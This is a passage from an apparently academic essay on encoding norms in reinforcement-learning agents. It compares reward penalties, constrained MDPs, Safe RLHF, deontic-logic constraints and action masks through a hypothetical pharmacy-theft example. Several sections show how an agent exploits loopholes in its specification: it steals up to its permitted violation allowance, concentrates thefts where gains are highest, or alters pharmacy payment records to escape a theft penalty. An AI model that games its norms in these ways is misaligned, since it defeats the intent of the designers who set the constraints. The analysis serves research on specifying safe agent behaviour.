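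The researchers also repeated their 2024 experiment on giving up goods to bandits. The algorithm found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, where the researchers had earlier used 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved the same way.

The last experiment tested a change of norms. A norm forbade cutting wood, with a penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps the merchant gained permission to cut wood if it had none. The permission added an equal reward, which cancelled the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood from the second once the permission took effect, and then stopped. Because the agent learns a separate value estimate for each norm, a designer can suspend or restore a norm without retraining the agent from the beginning.

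### The Pac-Man experiments

The algorithm needs too much computation for large problems. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) therefore combines restraining bolts with two neural-network methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in limited steps.

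They used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a short time. The agent earned 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning. It lost 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost caught it. The researchers then added norms, such as a ban on eating ghosts and a conflicting duty to eat one before the score reached 100. Another norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, required the agent to stop for a turn if it broke the ban by eating a ghost.

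The researchers ran 100 trials for each set of norms to find penalties between 50 and 5,000. They then trained 20 policies with the best penalties and tested each policy on 10,000 games. The following results come from agents that received a list of game features, such as the positions of the ghosts.

| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Missed deadlines per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
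| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one by 100 points | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one by 100 points | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% |
| As above, and stop after eating a ghost | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% |
| As above, and stop after eating a ghost | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% |

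With a simple ban on eating ghosts, the penalties worked very well. The DQN agents ate about one ghost in every 110 games, and the PPO agents about one in every 210. Two other methods, which plan with a logical model of the game, had averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, and a normative supervisor, a separate component that corrects the agent's choices, had averaged 0.02 in a larger maze. The DQN agents' average score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because they gave up the points for eating ghosts. Even with a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times what a ghost was worth, they could still eat ghosts and occasionally did.

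When the norms conflicted, the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost, early in the game. PPO came close to this. DQN mostly avoided ghosts, often missed the deadline and won only 18 per cent of its games. It did much better once the researchers added the duty to stop after eating a ghost, using a new set of penalties they had searched for. The DQN agents never broke that duty, and the PPO agents broke it about three times in a thousand games. On this evidence, penalties can handle contrary-to-duty obligations in a fairly complex setting, but the results depend heavily on the training method and the penalty values chosen.

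The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned not to eat ghosts, with 0.0009 violations per game, but training failed when the norms conflicted. The researchers attribute the failure to the delay between the agent's decisions and the penalty for missing the deadline, which makes the two hard for the agent to connect.

### Strict priorities and unavoidable risk

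The 2025 algorithm gives norms strict priority over the agent's task. Neufeld and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in risky environments. They imagine a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some chance of a collision, so under strict priority the car would stay in the garage, where the chance is zero.

The pharmacy agent has the same problem if one trip in a hundred ends in accidental non-payment. Queueing has 0.01 expected violations and leaving has none, so under strict priority the agent leaves, whatever the medicine is worth. A penalty would have to exceed 400 at V = 10 and 7,600 at V = 100 to make the agent leave. A side constraint against deliberate theft would allow it to queue in both cases. Minimising expected violations can therefore be stricter than respecting a constraint when accidents are possible, and more lenient when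 one violation would prevent others.

Neufeld and colleagues solve this by relaxing the priorities. They rate each policy by its game score plus its compliance with each norm, with compliance weighted by a number b, or by b² for a higher-ranked norm. A very large b makes the priorities nearly strict. They used b = 10. In one case they then examined, the agent had to eat a ghost by 100 points and was allowed to eat only blue ghosts. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important norm, the deadline, but made compliance with the rule about which ghosts to eat much worse.

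This seems a sensible way to choose among policies, since few people would want a car that never leaves the garage. But it again lets the agent weigh norms against the end and against each other, which side constraints are supposed to rule out. A penalty can make the agent cautious about a violation in proportion to its probability. That probability is the only basis for treating a remote risk of theft differently from a decision to steal, unless the designer builds the difference into the violation condition.

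### Good and bad, right and wrong

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) raises a more basic objection, about what a reward can mean. It draws on metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that morality shares with other normative domains, such as law and self-interest. That theory distinguishes deontic concepts, such as right, wrong and forbidden, from evaluative concepts, such as good, bad and better. Goodness comes in degrees, as when one meal is better than another, but on the standard view rightness does not, so an act is either permissible or impermissible.

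Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can't represent right or wrong, because it is a number and comes in degrees. It could represent how good or bad an action is, or how strong a reason there is for or against it. These interpretations fit only imperfectly, because promises and harms are different kinds of reason, but a single reward function turns everything into amounts that the agent can add together. In the pharmacy, a penalty of 10 could mean that theft is bad to degree 10, or that there is a reason of that strength against it, but not that the agent must not steal.

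Knoks and Slavkovik think that actions and policies in reinforcement learning can be right or wrong. An action can be right by a given standard if it is part of the best policy under a reward function that represents that standard. Moral rightness would therefore need a moral reward function, separate from the reward for the task. A 2019 system by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues learned from demonstrations to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise it because its learned reward mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts. In their view, this mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral.

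The same criticism applies to R′. With a penalty of 10, the best policy at V = 100 is to steal, so stealing is right by the standard of R′. We need some other standard to call it a mistake. An agent that maximises R′ perfectly still cannot choose the wrong means in Parsons's sense.

Restraining bolts partly answer this objection. An automaton either reaches its violation state or doesn't, so violation becomes a matter of degree only when the designer multiplies it by a penalty and adds the result to the reward. The 2025 version also keeps a separate function for each norm until that last step, using methods from Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer that group's work to Noothigattu's, but they object to the group's fixed ranking of values because the importance of moral considerations can change with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping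 a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

How much this objection matters depends on what the designer wants. A large enough penalty can produce the same behaviour as a prohibition in every situation the designer foresaw, even if the number doesn't mean "forbidden". Knoks and Slavkovik present their framework as one criterion among others and acknowledge that philosophers disagree about much of it. But the distinction between a penalty and a prohibition helps explain why the behaviour changes in situations the designer did not foresee. The agent only compares the penalty with other amounts, and a large enough gain will exceed it.

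### Fines and prices

People can also treat a penalty as an amount to pay. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly selected centres for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, less than $3 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The researchers removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week and kept counting for four more weeks.

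Late arrivals at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force and about 19 after it was removed. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and now they saw it as a service they could buy. After the fine ended, they still saw it as a service, which was now free. The other explanation involves only self-interest. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they had no reason to forget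 this when the fine ended.

Only the first explanation supports the idea that a price can replace a norm. The study is also small, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, surveyed people about a similar situation and got the opposite result. Fines reduced lateness, and people returned to their original behaviour once the fines ended. In a 2019 summary of the work, they also reported that they did not find the change in moral and social attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. Their respondents were answering questions about an imaginary day-care centre and may be wrong about what they would do, so the survey doesn't refute the original finding, but it does make it unwise to treat that finding as a general law about fines.

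At least on the first explanation, a standard reinforcement-learning agent could not respond as the parents did, because it has no existing reluctance that a small penalty could displace. With a penalty of 2, the pharmacy agent steals exactly as often as it would with none. The study is therefore not evidence that penalties make artificial agents behave worse. It is relevant because the parents, if a norm did guide them at first, may have held back for a reason other than cost, whereas the pharmacy agent weighs the penalty against its other rewards from the start.

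### How penalties do on the five tests

A penalty easily determines which of two means an agent chooses to reach the same end. If paying and stealing always work and otherwise earn the same reward, even a penalty of 0.01 for stealing makes the agent choose to pay.

A norm should not give way merely because the end matters more, and penalties fail this test. With any fixed penalty, theft becomes worthwhile once V is high enough, although a designer who knows the highest possible V can set the penalty high enough to prevent this. A restraining bolt can also include an exception for emergencies. But a buyer's offer still raises V, and a high enough offer will outweigh the penalty. Penalties also allow the agent to commit one violation to prevent others.

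Restraining bolts pass the test of how an agent behaves after a violation if the designer writes the contrary-to-duty obligation and sets suitable penalties. The merchant and Pac-Man both followed such obligations while still treating the original norm as in force. A penalty for each theft, with no further norm, gives an agent that has stolen the medicine no reason to return it or pay for it.

A penalty can distinguish between types of act, but only if events are labelled correctly. A violation condition can describe a sequence of events, so it can distinguish theft from collecting a box that the patient has already paid for. Neufeld and colleagues assume that correct labels are available, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and that wrong labels would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. Suppose the label *pay* depends on the pharmacy's records, and altering them reduces the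 agent's reward by 1. Altering the records and taking the medicine is then worth V − 2, which is always more than queueing is worth. A penalty for theft, however large, would not apply to this option.

Penalties pass the test of taking part in the agent's own choice, because they affect the values the agent uses to compare its options and therefore its plans from the first step. At V = 3, an agent with a large enough penalty has no reason to visit the pharmacy.

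A penalty in the reward makes the norm part of the agent's end, which the reward represents. Once the designer subtracts a penalty for stealing, the end changes from the patient having the medicine to getting as much value as possible from the medicine, minus the penalties for any thefts. Paying and stealing then produce different amounts of the same thing, and the agent still chooses between them by efficiency.

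## Can a norm be a limit on expected violations?

A constrained MDP keeps the norm out of the reward and sets a ceiling d on expected violations:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}N(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

J_R is the expected return from the original reward, and J_C is the expected cost, here the discounted count of violations. With several norms, each has its own cost and upper limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) developed the theory for engineers who must optimise one quantity, such as delay, while keeping others within limits.

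In the pharmacy, a designer can now specify "at most one theft in ten trips" without deciding how many points a theft should cost.

### How the multiplier finds its level

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the ceiling back into a penalty and let an algorithm adjust it. This adjustable penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

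The agent looks for the policy that maximises its return minus a penalty of λ for each expected violation. The algorithm raises λ while expected violations exceed the limit d and lowers it when they fall below d.

Suppose V is 10 and d is 0.1, and that after each round of training the algorithm adds the excess over the ceiling to λ. At first λ is 0, so the agent steals on every trip, which exceeds the ceiling by 0.9 and raises λ by 0.9 per round. After six rounds λ is 5.4, more than theft's advantage of 5 over queueing, so the agent switches to queueing. It is now 0.1 below the ceiling, so λ falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 5. The agent then steals for one round, λ rises by 0.9, and the cycle repeats.

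From then on the agent steals in one round out of ten, which is exactly what the ceiling allows. The best single policy does the same thing at random, queueing nine times in ten and stealing once:

$$0.9\times 4+0.1\times 9=4.5$$

This mixture is typical of constrained MDPs. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. In the pharmacy example, which has one constraint, the extra action is theft.

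The multiplier settles at 5 because a theft gains the agent 5. At V = 100 it settles at 23, and the best policy is worth 78.3, but the agent still steals only one time in ten. A fixed penalty of 10 deterred theft at V = 10 and failed at V = 100, whereas the ceiling holds at both values. The algorithm needs time to find the new multiplier, however. If the multiplier starts again from zero at V = 100, the agent steals in each of the first 26 rounds.

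The cycling also happens in real systems. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the usual update makes λ oscillate and overshoot, so agents break the limit during training. The usual update only accumulates past excesses, so the paper added two terms, one for the present excess and one for how fast it is changing, which damped the oscillations. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) adds a further correction, because the accumulated sum grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe.

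### Accidents and the spare allowance

Suppose again that one purchase in a hundred ends in accidental non-payment because the card reader fails. Queueing then results in 0.01 expected violations, and the best policy at V = 10 depends on the ceiling as follows.

| Ceiling d | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always leaves | 0 |
| 0.005 | Queues on half of trips, otherwise leaves | 2 |
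| 0.01 | Always queues | 4 |
| 0.05 | Queues on 96% of trips, steals on 4% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | Queues on 91% of trips, steals on 9% | 4.5 |

With a ceiling of zero, the agent can't go shopping at all. A designer might choose 0.05 to leave a comfortable margin for accidents, but the agent uses up the margin by stealing. If p is the probability of theft, then

$$p+0.01(1-p)=0.05$$

and p is about 0.04.

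The agent behaves like an honest shopper only when the ceiling is exactly 0.01 and the reader keeps failing at the same rate. If the shop repairs the reader so that it fails half as often, the agent starts to steal on about one trip in 200, because theft is the most profitable use of the violations the ceiling still allows.

The constraint doesn't distinguish accidents from choices, because one theft adds as much to the expected count as a hundred honest purchases. The designer could change the cost to count only decisions to take medicine without paying. With a ceiling of zero, the agent would then queue, whatever the medicine was worth. But the distinction would come from the designer's definition of a violation, and a ceiling of zero on one labelled action has the same effect as deleting that action.

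### Branches the agent did not take

By Bellman's principle, an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP remains optimal from every state the agent reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that a constrained MDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) explain his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. With probability one half, the process enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between two regions. One pays $10 a step. The other pays $20 a step, but the process spends 10 per cent of its time there in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5 per cent.

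An agent that starts at y can choose the $20 region, since 10 per cent is within the limit. An agent that arrives at y from the beginning can't, because the average over both branches would be 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 per cent. It has to accept $10 a step because of a branch it already knows it has not taken.

The same thing can happen in the pharmacy. Suppose a dispatcher sends the agent at random to one of two shops at V = 10, with a ceiling of 0.125. The card reader fails on one purchase in five in the first shop and never fails in the second. Accidents in the first shop use up 0.1 of the 0.125, which leaves enough for the agent to steal on 5 per cent of its visits to the second. If the dispatcher had always used the second shop, the agent could steal there on 12.5 per cent of visits, even though the shop, its owner and its medicine would be the same.

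Chong and colleagues reply that a form of Bellman's principle still holds. The policy is optimal at y for a different problem, in which the limit is 5 per cent because the other branch has used up the rest. They concede that this would probably not satisfy Haviv, and they give an example in which the limit becomes too loose. Someone with a very small chance of winning the lottery wants to limit the expected share of time they are broke to 30 per cent. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because even certain ruin in such an unlikely branch barely affects the average.

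A single limit on expected violations can therefore let an agent break a norm in exactly the cases where the end matters most. Suppose the medicine's value V is 10 on nine trips out of ten and 100 on the tenth, no accidents occur, and one ceiling of 0.1 covers all trips. A theft gains 5 on an ordinary trip and 23 on a valuable one. The best policy never steals when V is 10 and always steals when V is 100, which keeps the average at 0.1 thefts per trip. A separate ceiling for each value of V would prevent this, if the designer knew to separate them.

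### Averages, tails and every trajectory

Part of the problem is that the limit applies to an average. An agent that steals one box on one trip in ten and an agent that steals ten boxes on one trip in a hundred both expect 0.1 thefts per trip. A limit on tail risk can distinguish them because it applies to the average over only the worst outcomes. In the worst 1% of trips, the first agent steals one box per trip and the second steals ten.

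Haviv recommended a stricter kind of limit, which applies to every trajectory, meaning every course that events might take. The table compares the three kinds of limit at V = 10, with a ceiling of 0.05 and the original 1 per cent risk of accidental non-payment.

| What must not exceed 0.05 | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Average violations over all trips | Queues on 96% of trips, steals on 4% |
| Average violations over the worst tenth of trips | Queues on half of trips, otherwise leaves |
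| Violations on any trip | Always leaves |

The two stricter limits stop the thefts, but they also stop half or all of the honest purchases. These limits depend on how violations are distributed, not on how they come about. Haviv's example has the same difficulty, since no policy meets the limit on every trajectory when chance can take the process to the region with 20 per cent bad states.

Even a limit that applies to every trajectory can permit some violations. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint*, studied policies whose long-run average cost stays within a limit with probability one. Over an endless series of trips, an agent that steals on every tenth trip satisfies such a limit if it is set at 0.1 thefts per trip.

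Chong and colleagues suggest applying constraints only to the consequences of the agent's decisions. In Haviv's example, this means setting no limit on the region the agent can't avoid, and a separate limit on each region it can choose. The agent then picks the $20 region wherever it started. This is close to what a norm on means requires, since people don't usually hold a shopper responsible for a faulty card reader. However, someone must decide in advance which consequences the agent controls.

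### From simulated robots to language models

For small problems with a known model, linear programming gives the exact solution to a constrained MDP. Neural networks need approximate methods. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented the first general method for them that came with a guarantee at every update. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated return, subject to two limits. The estimated cost must stay below d, and the new policy must stay within a KL divergence of δ from the old one. They proved that

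$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest expected change in cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, it allows the expected cost to exceed the ceiling by 14. The method did enforce its constraints in simulated robot locomotion, so it can perform much better than the worst case in the proof.

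Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formalise safe exploration. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, to measure progress, and OpenAI released it in November 2019. The next year, Stooke and colleagues set a new best result on Safety Gym with their improved multiplier.

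*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when someone asks how to become a serial killer, so Dai and colleagues had people judge the two separately. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

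"Safe RLHF" first states the intended constraint, that no response to any prompt should have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the paper instead limits the expected cost and adjusts a multiplier during training. Because the costs are graded, very safe responses can offset a harmful one. For example, if one response has a cost of 4 and four others each have a cost of −1, the average is zero.

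Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of training. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges rated the final model as considerably more helpful. The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new data, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model. A separate experiment compared the multiplier more directly with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The five most extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse on the two combined than the adjustable multiplier.

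*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and updates the logarithm of λ to keep the multiplier positive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that replace the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. The move away from simple averages suggests that researchers share at least some of the worry about them.

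### Restricting policies with deontic logic

A designer can also state the limit as a logical formula. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so it takes the shortest route. The designer also wants it to avoid a children's playground. Because wind can blow the drone off course, the designer can't require it to succeed every time, but can oblige it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, for example. This resembles a constrained MDP, but the limit applies to the probability of an event rather than a discounted sum of costs, so a violation far in the future counts as much as an early one.

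Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an algorithm that finds a good policy among those that satisfy such a formula. They describe the reward as the agent's mission and the formula as a norm on how the agent pursues it, which is very close to Parsons's division of labour. In the pharmacy, the formula could be

$$P_{\ge 0.95}\big(\neg\textit{unpaid}\;\,U\;\textit{home}\big)$$

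which requires a probability of at least 0.95 that the agent gets home without having left a shop with an unpaid box. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts from a policy that satisfies the formula, which it finds by maximising the probability of compliance.
2. It calculates the policy's expected return, and the probability of compliance from each state.
3. In each state, it works out what the probability of compliance would be if the agent took each of the available actions there.
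4. It discards the actions that fall below the threshold.
5. It switches to the remaining action with the highest value if this improves the return.
6. It repeats these steps until no action changes.

This gives the right answer in the pharmacy, where the ceiling of 0.05 did not. Queueing has a 0.99 probability of compliance, so it stays on the list. Stealing has a probability of 0, so the algorithm discards it whatever V is. The policies are deterministic, so the agent can't queue most of the time and steal occasionally. Because the algorithm checks each state separately, the agent also can't save its allowance for the trips on which the medicine is worth 100.

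Makarova and Abbas prove that the result is a local optimum, a policy that no single change of action can improve without breaking the constraint. They tested the algorithm on two small problems, where they could find the true optimum by checking every policy. In a problem with four states, the agent had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.4, and the algorithm raised the expected return from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. In a grid with six states, it got stuck at an expected return of 26.03, although the best policy had a return of 78.71. Random exploration helped it escape, but on a harder formula for the same grid, the best setting reached the true optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

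The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that if each new action meets the threshold in its own state, the whole policy still meets the threshold from the start. Suppose the agent visits two shops, the threshold is a 0.85 probability of compliance, and the first shop carries an unavoidable 5 per cent risk of a violation. In the second shop, the agent switches from a safe method of payment to a more profitable one with a 15 per cent risk. The new method just meets the threshold when judged from the second shop, so the algorithm can allow it without counting the risk already run in the first. But the probability of compliance for the whole trip is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is below the threshold.

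### The limit and the five tests

When paying and stealing are equally efficient, a limit of zero thefts makes the agent pay. Under a higher limit, the agent has no reason to prefer paying until it has used up its allowance, so if the limit is one theft in ten, it may steal that often for no gain. Even a very small penalty for stealing would make it always pay. So would the deontic method, because it discards theft before comparing returns.

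The constrained MDP does better than a fixed penalty when the end becomes more valuable, since the limit stays where the designer set it. It passes fully only when the limit is zero, because otherwise the agent steals within its allowance, and if V varies from trip to trip, it steals where V is highest. The limit also allows one violation to prevent others. If the agent's faulty software will leave two boxes unpaid unless it steals a repair tool, a limit of one theft requires it to steal the tool. The deontic method rules out theft at every V, but it would still allow a small risk of violation for a large enough gain.

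A designer can add a second constraint on what the agent does after a violation, such as requiring it to repay every theft. At V = 10, stealing and repaying is worth 6, which is still more than queueing, so the agent steals on one trip in ten and always repays. The more basic problem is that the model doesn't treat any theft within the agent's allowance as wrong, because only a whole policy can exceed the limit. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm has a different weakness. Once the agent can no longer satisfy the formula, every action becomes available again, so an agent that has walked out with one unpaid box may steal another.

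Both methods rely on someone to classify acts. Makarova and Abbas's logical model can attach a type to each action, but in their translation the types are the MDP's own actions, such as "east", which are closer to bare movements than to kinds of act such as theft. Safe RLHF has an advantage because its cost model can classify responses that nobody labelled in advance, though in the final round its classifications of test responses as safe or harmful were correct 86 per cent of the time.

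Limits of both kinds affect the agent's choice of a whole plan, because they determine which policies are available. At V = 3, queueing isn't worthwhile, so a limit of zero keeps the agent at home. With a limit of 0.1, the agent goes to the pharmacy one time in ten, and only to steal.

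## Can a norm be a list of unavailable actions?

An action mask gives listed actions zero probability before the agent chooses. If the designer of the pharmacy agent lists "take without paying", the agent can only queue or leave. The designer doesn't need to find a penalty larger than 0.2V + 3, and the agent has no allowance of thefts to use up.

Masks are standard in programs that play complicated games, where most actions are impossible at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 actions. One of them is buying an item, which a player can't do without enough gold. Using a mask for a norm means treating theft like a purchase the player can't afford.

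### From scores to probabilities

The neural network behind a policy usually gives each action a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a mask, the probability of action a in state s is

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{(1-N(s,a))\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b (1-N(s,b))\,e^{z_b}}$$

N(s,a) is 1 when action a in state s violates the norm, as it was for penalties. In practice, programmers replace the score of each listed action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability almost zero.

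The mask also changes what the agent learns. In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have equal scores, and the agent chooses the first and earns a reward of 1. An ordinary update raises the first score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. If a mask excludes the third action, the update raises the first score by 0.67, lowers the second and fourth by 0.33 each, and leaves the third unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy. Because the third score doesn't change, the agent learns nothing about whether the masked action is good or bad.

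In the pharmacy, suppose all three scores start at 0 and training under the mask moves queueing to 3 and leaving to −3.

| Action | Score after training | Probability with the mask | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 3 | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Take without paying | 0 | 0% | 4.7% |
| Leave | −3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Without the mask, the agent steals on about one trip in 21. That figure depends only on how strongly training favoured queueing over leaving. If the agent then keeps learning, it will find that theft earns more reward and will steal on nearly every trip.

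### Training with a mask and then removing it

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. In games of at most 200 steps, the agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. On each step the agent had to pick a square containing a unit it could command. A random pick was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target, but still allowed some other impossible commands.

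| Map | Points with the best penalty | Points with a mask | Points after removing the mask | Invalid picks after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid picks but gathered almost nothing. A penalty of 1 point per invalid action stopped the agent from scoring even on the smallest map. The masked agents reached 40 points on every map. When the researchers removed the mask, these agents lost more than half of their points on the two largest maps and wasted most of their steps on invalid picks. They still did far better there than the penalised agents, so they had learned something useful about the task while training under the mask.

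*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper drop in score than the earlier experiment. The researchers trained agents in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration, and their strongest type of agent averaged 45.6 points with a mask and −0.9 without it. In a simpler dungeon game, where agents trained with or without a mask did equally well, removing the mask cut the score from 1.0 to 0.3. The researchers explain that the mask determines which actions are valid, so the network gets no training signal for telling situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't.

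They also found a reason to prefer masks to penalties during training. A neural network uses many of the same parameters in different situations, so an agent that learns not to take an action in one place becomes less likely to try it elsewhere. In Craftax, an agent can descend only at a staircase, and without a mask it spends a long time learning not to descend in corridors. The probability that an unmasked agent would descend when it did reach a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001. A pharmacy agent that receives many penalties for carrying out unpaid boxes could similarly become less likely to carry out a paid one.

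Zabounidis and colleagues got most of the benefit of both approaches by training the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. With these predictions in place of the mask, the Craftax agent scored 43.2. This is an improvement for a norm because the agent's own network now contains some information about what is permitted, and people can inspect and correct it there. But the agent learned this information from correct labels and still needs the predictions to filter its actions.

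In these games, excluded actions are mostly useless, whereas theft is the most efficient way to get the medicine. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer parallel, a simulated walking robot with a mask that kept the total power of its motors below a limit. An agent trained without the limit did slightly better than the best masked agent, and it almost always used actions that the mask would have excluded. When the excluded actions work better, an agent that keeps learning after the mask is removed has an incentive to adopt them.

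### From norm to condition

A masked agent has no control over whether it steals. In Parsons's terms, the mask therefore removes theft from the agent's means and turns the norm into a condition. The agent is like the walker who goes round the field because of the fence, although the designer put the fence there because the field belongs to someone else.

Definitions in research on masks often combine the two kinds of limit. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid if it is both applicable and safe. Stolz and colleagues exclude actions that are physically impossible, forbidden by a formal specification or clearly counterproductive. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop an agent wasting time in training. But a norm on means selects among actions the agent could take, and neither definition separates those from actions it couldn't take.

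Parsons argues that error is possible because the actor has a range of choice and a normative orientation guides that choice. A mask leaves the agent only permitted means, so it can't choose a wrong one, though it can still fail to get the medicine if the shop runs out. It chooses among the remaining actions by expected return, so efficiency is still its only norm.

Violations can still happen. If the card reader fails and nobody notices, an agent that chose to queue arrives home with a box it hasn't paid for. The mask on "take without paying" doesn't determine what the agent should do next. The designer could add another mask that excludes every action except going back to pay. That would produce the right behaviour, but only by leaving the agent no alternative, and only if the designer foresaw the situation.

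Conflicts between norms are worse. Suppose that at closing time the agent is holding a box it can't pay for. One mask blocks leaving with the box, another blocks putting it down anywhere but its shelf, which is now locked, and a third blocks staying in the shop. If these are the agent's only actions, every score becomes −100,000,000. Softmax gives equal scores equal probabilities, so the agent picks one of the three violations at random, however much they differ in seriousness. If the formula uses exact zeros instead, it divides zero by zero and the probabilities are undefined. An agent that was penalised for violations would pick the one with the smallest penalty, all else being equal.

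### Walking out of the door

In the pharmacy example, "take without paying" has so far been a single action. A robot is more likely to have actions such as picking up a box, paying and walking out of the door. Walking out is the same movement whether or not the agent has paid, so the designer has to decide when to mask it.

| Mask | Unpaid box | Box paid for online | No box | Unpaid box, altered records |
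|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never walk out | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Never walk out with a box | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| Never walk out with a box recorded as unpaid | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| What the norm requires | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

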